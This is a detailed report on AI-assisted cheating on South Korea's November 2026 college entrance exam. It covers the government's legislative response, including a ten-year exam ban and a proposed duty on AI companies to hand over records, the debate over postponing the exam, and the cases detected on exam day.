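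The policy is still useful despite these gaps. An industry source told 윤 that the prospect of a search after the exam would deter some attempts, though nobody could prevent cheating completely. That seems right for a candidate tempted to use an ordinary chatbot who does not know how long its records last. A candidate who has planned carefully is less likely to be deterred, and may also be the hardest to catch in the exam room.

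### The privacy argument

To find photographs of the exam, a company would also have to check pictures that users uploaded for other reasons, including medical records and private letters. Most of the people affected would have no connection to the Suneung. An industry source told 최 that real-time tracking would mean constantly collecting and monitoring personal information, which AI companies would find hard to accept.

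Supporters of a search can reply that software would do the comparing and no employee would need to see pictures that didn't match. Searching existing records from a few hours of one day is also much less intrusive than permanent monitoring. These are good arguments for a single narrow search, but Lee also wanted to require AI companies to provide data for state qualification exams. With exams throughout the year, an exceptional search could become routine, and companies might have to keep data longer than they otherwise would.

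A search could also wrongly connect people to cheating. A student who let a relative use their account might have to explain it to the police, and online accusers might treat the investigation as proof. The government says it will not look through every candidate's AI records and will act only on specific suspicions. That would protect most users, but it is hard to reconcile with the president's order to check every upload. If officials intend to follow the narrower policy, they should say that it replaces the order.

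A compromise would be to ask the companies first for the number of close matches during each paper, without names or conversations. Police could then seek warrants for individual accounts where other evidence justified it. The companies would still have to scan users' uploads, but the government would learn little about people who had done nothing wrong. The count would also help to estimate how many people tried this kind of cheating through the participating services, which a confession and a handful of seized devices cannot show. The estimate would be rough, since some matches would be innocent and one candidate could upload many pictures.

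### What the companies have handed over

Three days after the exam, 손 (2026), in *수능 끝나도 AI 부정행위 추적 계속…지난해 수능까지 조사 확대*, reported that the government was working with AI companies to investigate uploads of the exam papers and might refer suspicious cases to the police. On 27 November, Jung still described comparing AI and telecommunications records as a government plan and warned that it could take time.

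By early December, neither the government nor any of the companies had announced any transfer of usage records. Investigators may have requested some confidentially, since police rarely publish the details of an active case. The government also had not reported how many matching uploads the companies had found, or whether they had started searching for them.

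## What did the government and the ruling party agree on 18 November?

On the morning of 18 November, the day before the exam, the government and the ruling party met at the National Assembly and made several promises, including a law to make AI companies hand over such records. At this kind of formal consultation, called a party-government meeting (*dangjeong*), the cabinet and the ruling party agree on policy and bills before the bills go to the Assembly, but they can't change the law there.

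Prime Minister Han Seong-sook and Kim Min-seok, the leader of the Democratic Party, gave the opening statements. The party's floor leader, Education Minister Choi Kyo-jin and the president's senior secretary for political affairs were also due to attend, according to *당정, '수능 AI 부정행위' 대책 협의회* (박재하, 2026). Han asked the party to change the law so that cheats could face an exam ban of up to ten years, and to consider applying the change to the next day's exam, and Kim agreed to both requests.

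Afterwards, officials and the party's chief spokesperson listed the results for reporters. Some needed no new law, some were promises to legislate, and others were only ideas to consider.

| Outcome | Status on 18 November | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges for cheating | Already possible | Unchanged |
| Protection of proctors from lawsuits | Insurance in place, legal help promised | Legal help included in the exam-ban bill |
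| Ten-year exam ban, starting with this exam | Promised as a bill | Through the education committee, not yet law |
| Expulsion from university and limits on readmission | Promised as a bill | No committee vote announced |
| Duty on AI companies to hand over records | To be "actively reviewed" and pursued | No bill text announced |
| Tip-off reward | To be considered | Open for reports under an existing law |
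| Government task force | Agreed | At work since 24 November |

The checks announced on 17 November were the main measures that applied to candidates the next morning. Han promised careful supervision so that the checks would not lower honest candidates' marks, and asked the public to put up with the emergency alerts. An education ministry official said that liability insurance would protect proctors and that the state would provide lawyers and take charge of any lawsuit.

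### Was the ten-year ban already in force?

According to *與 “부정행위 응시제한 10년”* (김희정, 2026), Kim first raised the longer ban on 16 November, when he said the party would consider extending bans from five years to ten. The five-year ban applied to some other state exams, not to the Suneung.

Kim was more definite on 17 November, when he told the party's lawmakers that the Suneung ban should rise from one year to ten, starting with that week's exam. The Korea Herald's *Ruling party leader says will push for 10-year exam ban* (2026) reports his argument that ten years would effectively bar cheats from the exam for good and would deter others.

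The government included the ten-year ban in the package it announced that afternoon. A news flash at 3:20 p.m. by 이지안 (2026), *수능 부정행위자, 응시 자격 제한 기간 10년으로 대폭 확대*, reported that the ban had increased to ten years. Yet the next morning, Han was still asking the party to change the law.

The government had announced a plan to legislate, as 조 made clear in a later article on the bill. But press coverage remained confused after the meeting. *당정 “수능서 AI커닝 시 형사 처벌, 입학 취소, 응시제한 10년* (배, 2026) described a "one-strike-out" system that would apply immediately, and on 20 November *'AI 커닝' 걸려도 응시 제한 없다?* (이데일리, 2026) referred to the ten-year ban as if the authorities had already imposed it.

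A person caught cheating on 19 November therefore faced a void result and a one-year ban under the law in force that day. A ten-year ban was possible only if the Assembly passed the bill with a clause applying it retroactively to that exam, and the clause survived any court challenge.

### What the bill says

The education committee's version amends the Higher Education Act and divides cheating into three levels. All three void the result.

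| Conduct | Exam ban |
|---|---|
| Using a device to photograph or send questions or answers, or to exchange information for answering, including with AI | 10 years |
| Taking the exam for somebody else, or having somebody else take it | 10 years |
| Leaking questions before their release, or obtaining or using leaked ones | 10 years |
| Merely possessing a communication device, and similar violations | 1 year |
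| Minor violations, such as not following a proctor's instructions | None |

The government could add comparable acts to the ten-year group by presidential decree. The bill would also extend the rules to universities' own admission tests.

The ban starts in the year after the exam. A student who cheated in the November 2026 Suneung would be banned from 2027 to 2036 and could next take the exam in November 2037 instead of November 2028. Someone who cheated at 18 would be 29 by then.

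That is severe, but Kim exaggerated in calling it effectively permanent. It would still let students apply for early-admission places that depend on school records and require no Suneung grade, unless a separate law closed that route, as the planned rules on expulsion and readmission might. Universities must already cancel a student's admission if the student forged documents or had someone else sit an exam. The new rules would cover students who are found to have cheated on the Suneung after they have enrolled.

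With three levels, small-scale copying and elaborate cheating with a device would no longer bring the same ban. But the levels make it much more important to prove what a candidate did with a device. A candidate found with a phone in a pocket would be banned for one year, while one shown to have used it to get an answer would be banned for ten. *AI 수능 부정 ‘10년 응시 제한’ 3주 내 입법해야 가능?* (박, 2026) lists proving intent and legislating retroactively among the authorities' main difficulties.

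Politicians had spoken of a ban of "up to" ten years. The committee's version sets the ban at exactly ten years for every serious case, so a candidate who photographed one question and gave up would get the same ban as the organiser of a large cheating ring.

This could conflict with the constitutional rule that the state may not restrict people's rights more than its purpose requires. Lawyers cited in *수능 부정행위 '10년 응시 제한' 딜레마* (강문정, 2026) say ten years might be excessive. In 2005 the Constitutional Court struck down a rule that automatically cancelled the driving licence of anyone who used a car to commit a crime, because the rule made no allowance for less serious cases. A ban of up to ten years, with the length depending on what the candidate did, would be easier to defend.

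### Can a new ban apply to an old exam?

Article 13 of South Korea's constitution bars the state from prosecuting people for acts that were not crimes at the time. The Criminal Act applies the same principle to punishments, so a court can't impose a harsher sentence that the Assembly introduced after the crime. These rules may not cover an exam ban, because it is an administrative penalty, which a ministry imposes without a criminal trial.

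The Constitutional Court looks at what a measure does as well as what the law calls it. In 2012 it allowed the state to put electronic ankle monitors on sex offenders whose crimes predated the monitoring law, because it considered monitoring a protective measure, not a punishment. In 2017 it rejected the retroactive use of longer workhouse terms for people who did not pay large fines, reasoning that locking people up is in effect a punishment.

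The strict rule for criminal punishment probably wouldn't apply to an exam ban, because a ban takes away an opportunity but not a person's liberty. Opponents could reply that the ban is meant to punish, and that losing access to most regular university places for ten years can do more harm than a fine.

Even if the strict rule doesn't apply, the court generally forbids laws that attach new burdens to events that are already over. It allows exceptions, for example where people could have expected the change or where an exceptionally strong public interest outweighs their trust in the old law. It is more lenient when a law changes the outcome of something still in progress.

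The General Act on Public Administration contains a similar rule. Officials should normally decide a penalty under the law in force at the time of the violation, but another law can make an exception. The ruling party planned to make such an exception. On 18 November, Han Jeong-ae, a Democratic Party lawmaker, introduced a bill that would apply the longer ban to anyone who cheated on this exam and received the official decision after the new law took effect.

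The education ministry's plan relied on the same idea. It would decide whether to void suspected cheats' results before official results came out on 11 December, but decide on exam bans separately. An official told 강문정 that 11 December was not a deadline for the ten-year ban. If the Assembly changed the law after that date, the ministry thought it might still be able to apply the new law to candidates whose bans were still undecided.

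Lawyers doubted that postponing the decision would solve the problem, and they seem to be right. The cheating ended on 19 November, and a later letter from the ministry doesn't change when it happened. The arrangement could also be unfair. If two candidates cheated in the same way, but the ministry finished one case before the law changed and the other after, the first candidate would be banned for a year and the second for ten.

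The government's best argument is that candidates were warned. By the morning of the exam, the prime minister and the ruling party's leader had both publicly called for a ten-year ban starting with that exam, so a candidate who cheated anyway could hardly have been surprised by one. But the warning was about a bill that the Assembly might change or reject, and people are normally entitled to rely on the law as it stands. At the meeting, the ministry official argued that a clear legal basis and a precise definition of who was covered would considerably reduce the constitutional risk. These would make the law less vague, but it could still be retroactive.

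The committee's version goes further than Han Jeong-ae's bill by covering cheating detected from 19 November onwards, even if the exam took place earlier. 조 gives the exams of November 2024 and November 2025 as examples.

One practical reason for this is that the existing one-year ban can expire before police prove the cheating. If they prove in January 2027 that a candidate cheated in November 2025, for example, the one-year ban would have covered only 2026. A ten-year ban counted from the same starting point would last until the end of 2035.

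But the argument about a warning doesn't work for those earlier exams, because nobody taking them could have known about a ten-year ban. The longer ban also can't deter cheating that has already happened. A lawmaker could still defend the ban as fair punishment, but that would make it look more like the kind of penalty that the constitution forbids the state to increase after the offence.

The safest solution would be to apply the ten-year ban only to future exams. Investigators could still prosecute earlier cheating, and the ministry could still void the results.

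### The duty on AI companies

After the meeting, the head of the government's policy coordination office said the basic purpose of the AI records law President Lee wanted was to require AI companies to provide, at the government's request, cases in which people had illegally sought answers to exam questions. According to *당정, 부정행위자 '대학 퇴학·재입학 제한' 법제화* (라창현, 2026), officials would "actively review" such a law and pursue it. This commitment was weaker than the promise of a ten-year ban, for which a bill was ready the same day.

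The description did not specify who could request the conversations. Police can already seek a warrant for a suspect's conversations, so a law that only required companies to obey valid warrants would add little for those in South Korea. Letting the education ministry demand conversations without a warrant would be a bigger change, but it would raise problems under the constitution's protections for privacy and private communications.

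In 2022, the Constitutional Court accepted that investigators could ask phone companies for subscribers' names without a warrant, partly because the companies were free to refuse. It still required a way to tell the subscribers afterwards. A mandatory duty would remove the companies' freedom to refuse, and the contents of a conversation are far more private than a name, so the government would probably need a judge to approve any request for identifiable conversations.

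A narrower law could require companies only to preserve possible matches and report how many they found. Police would still need a warrant to identify anyone.

The law would also need to be enforceable against AI companies based abroad. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires foreign AI companies above a certain size to appoint a local representative. That gives officials someone to contact, but not necessarily access to the records. A fine might persuade a company that wants to keep doing business in South Korea to hand them over, but it could also force the company to choose between South Korean law and its home country's privacy law.

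A new duty to hand over existing records raises less of a retroactivity problem than the exam ban, because it changes how investigators gather evidence and does not increase the penalty for past cheating. However, users or companies may delete the records from this exam before any law takes effect.

### Which crimes can a cheat be charged with?

Criminal liability was the part of the government's warning that needed no new legislation. The essence of Han's message at the meeting was "If cheating is discovered, we will strictly impose criminal liability", according to *국무총리 "수능 부정행위 발견 시 '형사책임'* (라창현, 2026). Lee had already named obstruction of official duties and obstruction of business as offences in his post.

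The two offences cover different kinds of exam. Obstruction of official duties by deception applies to work done by public officials and carries up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won (about $7,500). Obstruction of business applies to other organisations' work, with the same maximum prison term but a higher maximum fine of 15 million won. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that prosecutors can't use the business offence for interference with public officials' duties.

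The education ministry and regional education offices run the Suneung, so the official-duties offence is the natural charge. Police used it against organisers of the phone cheating in 2004. The business offence better fits cheating in a private university's essay test. Police arrested a candidate on that charge after a test at Hanyang University on 29 November, according to 오. The suspect said he had copied the tax accountant's method.

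Courts have treated exam cheating as deception for decades. In 1986 the Supreme Court found that a man had obstructed official duties by posing as his brother in a test for a motorbike licence. In 1991 it found obstruction of business where applicants to a graduate school had obtained the questions beforehand and copied prepared answers onto their answer sheets without the proctors' knowledge. A Suneung candidate who hands in AI-generated answers as their own deceives the proctors in much the same way.

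The Supreme Court held in 2003 that prisoners who merely avoid the guards' attention while breaking prison rules do not commit the official-duties offence. In 2005, it held that a lawyer had committed the offence by using client visits as cover to smuggle phones into a detention centre. A Suneung candidate who forgets a phone in a coat is closer to the prisoners than to the lawyer, but the exam rules still allow the ministry to void the result.

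Failed attempts are also harder to prosecute in the Suneung than in a private university's test. To prove obstruction of official duties by deception, prosecutors must show that the deception actually prevented officials from doing their work properly or made it difficult. Attempting this offence is not a crime in South Korea. For obstruction of business, the charge that applies to a private university's test, a risk of interference is enough. A candidate whose hidden camera stopped working before it captured any questions might therefore escape conviction over the Suneung but be convicted over a private university's essay test.

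The five-year maximum is also a poor guide to likely sentences. For example, a senior teacher at a private girls' high school in Seoul leaked internal exam answers to his twin daughters, and the courts sentenced him to three years in prison for obstruction of business. His daughters each received a one-year sentence, suspended for three years, meaning they would go to prison only if they broke its conditions. The Supreme Court upheld their sentences in 2024.

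Most final-year high-school students are under 19, so the law treats them as juveniles. Prosecutors can send their cases to a juvenile court, which can order measures such as probation instead of a criminal sentence. For many first-time cheaters, losing a university place would probably matter more than the criminal penalty.

The limitation period for both offences, however, is seven years, so prosecutors could still charge somebody over the November 2023 exam until November 2030. But evidence such as exam papers may be gone long before then.

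### The opposition's position and the bill's progress

The People Power Party criticised the government for acting too late and doing too little. Its leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, called on the government to consider postponing the exam. The party also criticised the tip-off reward. After the meeting, the Democratic Party's spokesperson challenged the People Power Party to suggest an alternative. The opposition's public criticism focused more on the government's preparation and the reward than on the ten-year ban.

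On 24 November, the Democratic Party's floor leader promised to pass the longer ban during the Assembly's regular session. The floor leader also complained that the People Power Party had been boycotting the legislation and judiciary committee, according to 라창현 (2026), in *한병도 "'AI 커닝 방지' 고등교육법 개정안, 정기국회 내 처리*. That committee has to review the bill before the full Assembly can vote on it. A boycott can delay the bill or add to the dispute over it, but it can't stop the ruling party's majority from passing it.

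A subcommittee approved the bill on 30 November, and the education committee passed it on 2 December. The bill included a right to legal advice and representation for proctors who face complaints or lawsuits over how they handled cheating, unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

The Korea Herald's *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing 10-yr ban for cheating* (2026) reported that the legislation and judiciary committee would decide whether the ban could apply to past exams. The committee could remove the retroactive provision and keep the ten-year ban for future candidates. The regular session was due to end on 9 December, two days before the Suneung results, but the ruling party could pass the bill in an extra session.

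## Why was the exam not postponed?

Some politicians and teachers thought the government needed more time rather than more rules, and asked it to move the exam from 19 November. The education ministry ruled that out three days before the exam and did not change its mind.

### Who asked for a delay

Jang Dong-hyuk, the leader of the opposition People Power Party, wrote on Facebook on 16 November that candidates were panicking and the government had practically no plan. He pointed out that the tax accountant had used a miniature camera, so looking for smart glasses was not enough. He predicted confusion at the test sites and a string of lawsuits afterwards. *‘수능 연기’ 검토해야 한다* (김희은, 2026) reported that he wanted the government to consider a delay if it had no measures that would reassure candidates. Cheon Ha-ram, the floor leader of the small Reform Party, called outright for a delay until the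 sites had minimum protections such as metal-detector checks.

Private tutors made the other prominent calls for a postponement. Some are celebrities in South Korea because so many candidates take their online courses. Hyun Woo-jin, a mathematics teacher, wrote on 17 November that it would be right to wait until the authorities could prevent cheating and deal with it on the spot. He accepted that waiting would have drawbacks, asked President Lee to decide personally, and noted that there was still time until the papers were opened. He even wondered whether to discuss moving the whole academic year back by a semester (김동현, 2026, *현우진 "수능 미루는 편이 옳다"*).

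Yoo Dae-jong, who teaches Korean, wanted a delay only if the government could not guarantee a fair exam in every room, and he told candidates to keep preparing for 19 November. Jung Seung-je, who teaches mathematics, conceded that a delay would cause great confusion but said candidates deserved convincing measures against cheating before they sat the exam (최용락, 2026, *AI커닝 우려에 '일타강사' 정승제·유대종 "대책 없으면 수능 연기해야*).

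Other well-known figures asked only for stronger guarantees. 임 reported that Lee Ji-young, a social studies teacher, asked the state to promise that cheats would not undermine honest students' work. An admissions YouTuber with two million subscribers said the exam could be delayed even the day before, but mainly wanted the ministry to publish specific procedures.

All these appeals came before the prime minister announced the full package of checks on the afternoon of 17 November, so they were based on a much more limited plan. Hyun, for example, urged the government to form an emergency team, which it had done the previous morning.

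It is hard to know how many candidates wanted a delay. By 16 November, KICE's website had received nearly 500 posts demanding one, but even if a different candidate wrote each post, they would make up less than 0.1 percent of applicants. In an online survey of 1,028 students, repeat candidates and parents from 17 to 20 November, 90.7 percent said the AI cases had lowered their trust in Suneung results (세계일보, 2026, *수험생·학부모 90% “수능 못 믿겠다*). The newspaper commissioned the survey from a private academy, so the sample may not be representative. Respondents could also distrust the results and still want the exam to go ahead on schedule.

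### The government's reasons for going ahead

A ministry official told reporters on 16 November that the ministry was not considering a delay. Asked whether that would change if the ministry had no reliable way to detect cheating, the official said no. Education Minister Choi Kyo-jin told lawmakers the same day that a delay could cause greater confusion.

On 17 November, Vice Minister Choi Eun-ok said officials had discussed a delay after all, but were more worried about the security of the exam, confusion among candidates and disruption to admissions (이데일리, 2026, *교육차관 “수능 연기 논의했지만*). Workers at a printing plant in Sejong, the administrative capital, had already begun sending the exam papers to education offices around the country on 16 November.

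Regional education offices also presented the exam as ready to go ahead. The superintendent of South Gyeongsang province promised a specialist and metal detector checks at every site. But a teachers' union official in the province told the broadcaster KNN that candidates had often filed complaints or lawsuits accusing proctors of disturbing them, and that proctors had no clear standard for dealing with suspected cheaters (하영광, 2026, *수능 연기 없다지만*).

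One candidate asked a court to suspend the exam. The court refused on 18 November, saying a delay would seriously affect public welfare (최용락, 2026, *법원, 수험생이 낸 '수능 연기 신청' 기각*). That wording matches a legal test under which South Korean courts may not suspend an official decision if doing so could seriously harm public welfare. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a delay would have been better policy.

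### What the delays of 2017 and 2020 involved

The government had moved the Suneung four times before. In 2005 and 2010 it rescheduled the exam months in advance to avoid international summits. The other two delays are more useful comparisons.

On 15 November 2017, the day before the exam, a magnitude 5.4 earthquake hit the south-eastern city of Pohang. Inspectors found cracks in some of the city's 14 test sites and damage at reserve sites. Aftershocks continued, and candidates in Pohang could not safely sit the exam on the same day as everyone else, so the ministry postponed it nationwide by a week. *지진에도 미뤘던 수능* (안준영, 2026) calls this the only emergency postponement in the exam's history.

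The papers had already reached regional storage sites, so police and education officials had to guard them for another week. The question writers had to stay in isolation. Universities moved their essay tests and interviews, and the results came out six days later than planned. Some candidates had already thrown away their books and had to find or borrow replacements. The armed forces extended the leave of conscripts taking the exam.

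The pandemic delay was longer but much easier to organise. On 31 March 2020 the ministry moved the exam from 19 November to 3 December because schools had opened late. It also changed the deadlines for school records and for early and regular admission. Nobody had written the questions yet, so no papers needed guarding, and candidates could plan their revision around the new date. The ministry had time to arrange separate rooms for candidates in quarantine and hospital places for those with the virus.

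| | 2017 | 2020 | Proposed delay in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Less than a day | Nearly eight months | Three days at most |
| Length | One week | Two weeks | Not specified |
| State of the papers | In regional storage | Not yet written | Leaving the printing plant |
| Purpose of waiting | Safe exam rooms in Pohang | Making up for lost school time | Better protection against cheating |

The 2017 case weakens the government's argument about the papers. Their delivery was further along then than on 16 November 2026, and the authorities still kept them secure for a week. But a longer wait would have increased the risk of a leak, and leaked questions could help far more people cheat than hidden cameras could.

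The admissions calendar was a stronger reason. Many universities need Suneung grades to finish early admission, which must end before regular admission can start. Hanyang University held its essay test on 29 November, so a one-week delay would have left candidates three days between the two exams instead of ten. Universities could have moved their tests, as they did in 2017, but each would have had to find rooms and staff for a new date that did not clash with other universities' tests.

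### Was the risk serious enough?

The argument for a delay holds only if the risk was serious, better defences could be ready soon, and the harm from waiting was bearable.

By 17 November, the tax accountant's confession and the smart-glasses cases in other exams had given good reason to think AI-assisted cheating was possible in a supervised room. *수능, AI에 진작 뚫렸나* (채석원, 2026) reported four more smart-glasses cases that year, in middle- and high-school tests.

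Nobody knew how many people intended to cheat with AI in the Suneung. Candidates pointed to a claim that 8,000 miniature cameras had sold out (김희선, 2026, *AI 커닝 못 막으면 수능 미뤄라" VS "그 불안 누가 짊어지나*). One parent said her daughter had become very anxious after hearing that thousands had been sold, and feared that other people's cheating would lower her grades (Lee and Park, 2026, *Blame game erupts over last-minute Suneung checks*). But people buy small cameras for many reasons, and a sales figure doesn't show how many buyers were candidates.

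The first premise is therefore plausible, but the benefit of a delay depends on how many more cheaters the authorities could have stopped by waiting. That number is smaller than the total who might try to cheat.

### Could better defences have been ready soon?

Jung Seung-je, who admitted he was no expert, proposed searches as strict as those at airports, a ban on all electronic devices, and signal blocking at test sites. The exam already had the device ban, and the other two measures would have been hard to arrange quickly.

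The Assembly might have authorised compulsory searches in a week or two, but the equipment would have been harder to supply. An average site had about 420 candidates. If one airport-style lane can screen 150 people an hour, a site of that size would need three lanes to finish in an hour, and the country would need nearly 4,000, with trained staff for each.

Jamming was illegal and would also have cut off the neighbours' communications. Vice Minister Choi said it would be hard to catch every case without blocking communications at the source. ABC News reported that a ministry official, Song Geun-hyeon, mentioned requiring manufacturers to make smart devices flash or emit a sound while in use. Such a requirement could not have changed the devices people already owned. Song considered the use of thermal cameras very unlikely because of privacy concerns.

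Teachers' organisations did not expect a quick solution either. A spokesperson for the Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations said completely blocking AI-assisted cheating was realistically difficult. The Korean Teachers and Education Workers' Union said exam-room defences lagged behind the technology and that a day or two of tighter supervision would not solve the problem.

A week's delay would still have allowed simpler improvements in how staff carried out the checks. Proctors could have practised the new inspection, education offices could have bought more handheld detectors, and candidates would have had time to find clothes without buttons. Staff might then have caught some more cheats.

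People planning to cheat could also have used the extra week to prepare. One candidate who had wanted a delay told Park that a week without proper measures would probably just have meant more cheaters. To take invented figures, suppose 1,000 people planned to cheat on 19 November and the checks would stop 60 percent of them, so 400 would get through. If another week of preparation raised that rate to 70 percent, only 300 would get through. But if the publicity and extra time also increased the number of people trying by a third, about 400 would get through, the same as without a delay. The real effect could have gone either way.

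### Was the cost bearable?

South Korea could probably have postponed the exam by a week, as it did in 2017 with less than a day's notice. Officials spoke of greater confusion in 2026 but did not explain why the same delay would be so much worse this time, which made the minister's argument less convincing.

The proposals could not have been carried out in a week. In 2017 the authorities knew what they were waiting for and could inspect buildings or move candidates to other schools. Hyun wanted the means to prevent cheating to be in place, but there was no obvious date by which that would be done. New equipment and a new law might have taken months, and the academic year was due to start in March. Hyun's suggestion to move the whole academic calendar at least recognised the scale of the change, but schools, universities and employers could not have agreed on it in two days.

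So a short delay was manageable but would have brought only modest improvements, while a delay long enough for much stronger defences would have disrupted admissions for everyone. The government could also still investigate after the exam and void a cheat's result. This does little to help honest candidates if the cheat is never caught, or if universities fill their places before the investigation ends, but some cheats would have gone undetected in a postponed exam too.

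Given what officials knew by 18 November, keeping the date was the better choice, but by a smaller margin than their statements implied. A firm plan that needed one more week would have made a delay the better choice, but nobody calling for a delay had produced one.

### Had the government acted too late?

Critics had a stronger case against the government's preparation than for a delay. Jang asked what the government had been doing until then and called its response the height of incompetence and irresponsibility. Lee Ki-in, who led the Reform Party's emergency committee, asked how teachers were supposed to find technology that the state had not prepared for. On 17 November, the People Power Party said it would seek the dismissal of Prime Minister Han and Education Minister Choi.

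The authorities had a warning in May, when staff caught smart glasses at an English test, but KICE did not ban the glasses by name until October. KICE also holds a full mock Suneung every September, and the authorities could have used the one on 2 September 2026 to rehearse glasses inspections, time them and find out what confused proctors.

Officials could not have known the tax accountant's exact method before he confessed. But online suspicion about him had been growing for weeks, and since officials had considered cameras in glasses, they could reasonably have considered cameras elsewhere.

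The ministry first replied that the Suneung's exam rooms differed from those of the tax accountant exam, so the existing system allowed thorough supervision. This was not very reassuring, since the tax accountant also had two proctors nearby. The ministry also promised to add advice on hidden cameras to its instructions for proctors. Minister Choi told lawmakers he would stake the ministry's fate on an incident-free exam, though he admitted that detection would be imperfect.

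The education minister resigned on 22 November over the confusion that the last-minute measures had caused, saying he could not escape criticism for failing to prepare in advance (bdnews24, 2026, *South Korean education minister resigns after AI cheating fears disrupt college exam*). President Lee accepted his resignation. The ministry kept 11 December as the date for the results, so the admissions calendar it had wanted to protect did not change (김희은, 2026, *수능 성적 발표일(12월 11일) 미뤄질 가능성?*).

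## What was found on exam day and in the weeks after?

The November 2026 Suneung took place on schedule and without major disruption. One candidate in Gwangju told reporters that the checks on buttons and watches made her nervous at first, but she then worked as calmly as usual. Another had worried that an emergency alert would go off in the classroom, but relaxed from the second period because the inspection had gone more smoothly than expected. Parents outside the gates were anxious about the alerts all day, according to *“옷소매 검사 때...” 인공지능 악용 단속 긴장 속 수능 마친 수험생들이 털어놓은 속내* (방, 2026).

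The government sent three alerts, which rang loudly even on muted phones. The first went out at 8:30 a.m., ten minutes before the Korean paper began, and the second at 2:21 p.m., a minute after the English paper ended. On the standard timetable, only the third, at 2:57 p.m., fell during a paper, seven minutes into Korean history. That paper has fixed grade thresholds, so a brief distraction probably did less harm there than it would have in mathematics.

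### The 111 cases

On the evening of the exam, the education ministry reported 98 violations for carrying or using a banned electronic device. The next day it raised the figure to 111 because the first count had covered only the first four periods and test sites had since sent in more reports, according to *교육부 “수능 전자기기 부정행위 총 111건 적발”* (권, 2026).

| How the case came to light | Count on 19 November | Count on 20 November |
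|---|---|---|
| Alert at 8:30 a.m. | 31 | 31 |
| Alert at 2:21 p.m. | 11 | 11 |
| Alert at 2:57 p.m. | 7 | 12 |
| Other means, such as Wi-Fi signals | 44 | 52 |
| Suspected use during the exam | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 98 | 111 |

The alerts accounted for almost half of the cases. The two afternoon alerts exposed 23 devices that staff had not found in the morning, so repeating the alert was worthwhile. But the government had announced the plan two days earlier, so anyone intending to cheat had good reason to prepare for it. Many of the phones that rang at 8:30 probably belonged to people who had forgotten to hand them in.

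The ministry has described the devices in only the five cases where it suspected candidates had used them. In Gyeonggi province, staff caught a candidate with a miniature camera and Bluetooth earphones, then found a tablet in the candidate's bag. A candidate in South Chungcheong province was wearing smart glasses. One in Seoul photographed the question paper with a smartphone, and two others, one in Seoul and one in Gyeonggi, used smartphones in the toilet.

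The other 106 cases involved only the possession of devices (정, 2026, *'세무냥이' 모방한 수험생의 자백…앞선 논술고사 두 곳에선 안 걸렸다*). The ministry has not said how many were phones, watches or earphones.

As of 23 November, nobody had confirmed that any of the five had used AI, according to 김 (2026), in *수시 합격생이 수능서 부정행위, 합격 취소될까?⋯교육부 답변 보니*. The Korea Times' *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT* (2026) described them as caught red-handed, which may be right about the devices, but somebody with a phone in a toilet could be asking a chatbot for an answer, looking at notes or messaging a friend.

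### More cheating, or more checking?

The ministry gave the National Assembly a fuller count, as of 25 November, that included one more smart-device case. *수능 스마트기기 부정행위 112건 적발...지난해보다 3.6배 늘어* (박, 2026) reported the figures alongside those for the previous exam.

| Violation | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart devices | 31 | 112 | 3.6 times |
| Other electronic devices | 53 | 51 | −4% |
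| Writing after the bell | 102 | 127 | +25% |
| Breaking the fourth-period rules | 74 | 127 | +72% |
| Other, such as ignoring a proctor's instructions | 19 | 57 | 3 times |
| Total | 279 | 474 | +70% |

Violations that didn't involve devices also rose about 60 percent, from 195 to 311, which makes the smart-device figure less alarming. AI can't explain why more candidates wrote after the bell or worked on the wrong inquiry subject. A likelier reason is that thousands of extra staff were on duty and that proctors, knowing how closely the country was watching, reported things they might once have let pass.

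The alerts were also new. Without the 54 cases they exposed, the smart-device count would be 58, or 1.9 times the 2025 figure. That is not far above the 1.6-fold rise in violations without a device. This rough comparison suggests that most of the increase came from better detection and stricter reporting, though proctors might have found some of those 54 phones anyway. More candidates may also have brought devices, but these figures can't separate that from the effect of more checking.

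They also exclude anyone who escaped notice. The day after the exam, Prime Minister Han promised to "track down cases of cheating that went undetected at test sites" (Yi, 2026, *President calls for sweeping overhaul of national testing system*).

The ministry now wants to use metal detectors to stop banned items at the entrance and to develop a radio detector designed for exam sites. It estimates that education offices need about 40 billion won ($30 million) more for equipment, or roughly 30 million won for each test site. It also plans to pay proctors more.

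### The candidate with smart glasses

The suspect in the best-documented case is a 20-year-old high-school graduate who took the exam at a school in Cheonan, South Chungcheong.

*수능 AI 부정행위자, 이렇게 커닝했다…눈속임하다 딱 걸린 방법은* (박, 2026) reports that during the mathematics test, the candidate copied numbers onto the answer sheet without working out the questions, touched the frame of the glasses and went to the toilet twice. When the test ended, the candidate lay on the desk with a hood pulled low and hurriedly pushed something into a pocket. A proctor became suspicious and asked for the glasses, and the candidate calmly handed over an ordinary horn-rimmed pair.

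Each of these signs could be innocent, but together they were a good reason to look further. Proctors in middle and high schools had caught students in similar ways earlier in the year. Some of those students kept touching their glasses, and others tried to swap an ordinary pair for a smart one, according to *안경 쓰고 AI로 답 찾는다…시험장까지 파고든 '스마트 부정행위'* (이, 2026).

The morning inspection did not keep the glasses out of the exam room. A proctor exposed them by watching the candidate's behaviour and continuing to ask questions after seeing an ordinary pair. This is an encouraging sign that attentive supervision can work, but it requires someone equally alert in every room.

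The school called the police at 1:56 p.m., an hour and three quarters after the mathematics paper ended. Police questioned the candidate that day and sent them home. By the next morning, police had opened a formal criminal case against the candidate on suspicion of obstructing official duties by deception. *수능 시험장서 스마트안경 쓴 수험생, 경찰 입건…구속영장 신청도 검토* (정, 2026) reported that police were considering an arrest warrant. Less than an hour later, *경찰, 천안 '스마트안경' 수험생 조사 마쳐…"구속영장 검토 없어"* (오, 2026) reported that they were not.

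Investigators were examining the evidence and trying to find out whether anyone had helped. They had not announced whether the glasses captured any questions, whether an AI system answered them, or whether those answers were entered on the answer sheet. The ministry can void the result for possession alone, but prosecutors would have to prove much more than that.

### The police cases and the candidates' results

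On 23 November, the head of the National Office of Investigation said police were investigating four cases that test sites had reported through the emergency number, 112. The ministry counted five suspected users. It had already filed criminal complaints against some of them and expected to file the rest that day. The two counts may differ because one case reached the police through a complaint instead of an emergency call.

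On 27 November Jung still put the number of cases at four, and said they included smart glasses and miniature cameras. By early December police had not announced the outcome of any case. The Gyeonggi candidate's camera and earphones resemble the tax accountant's method more than a phone in a toilet does. But a failed attempt to obstruct official duties is not a crime in South Korea, so police need to find out whether the equipment was used and whether it worked.

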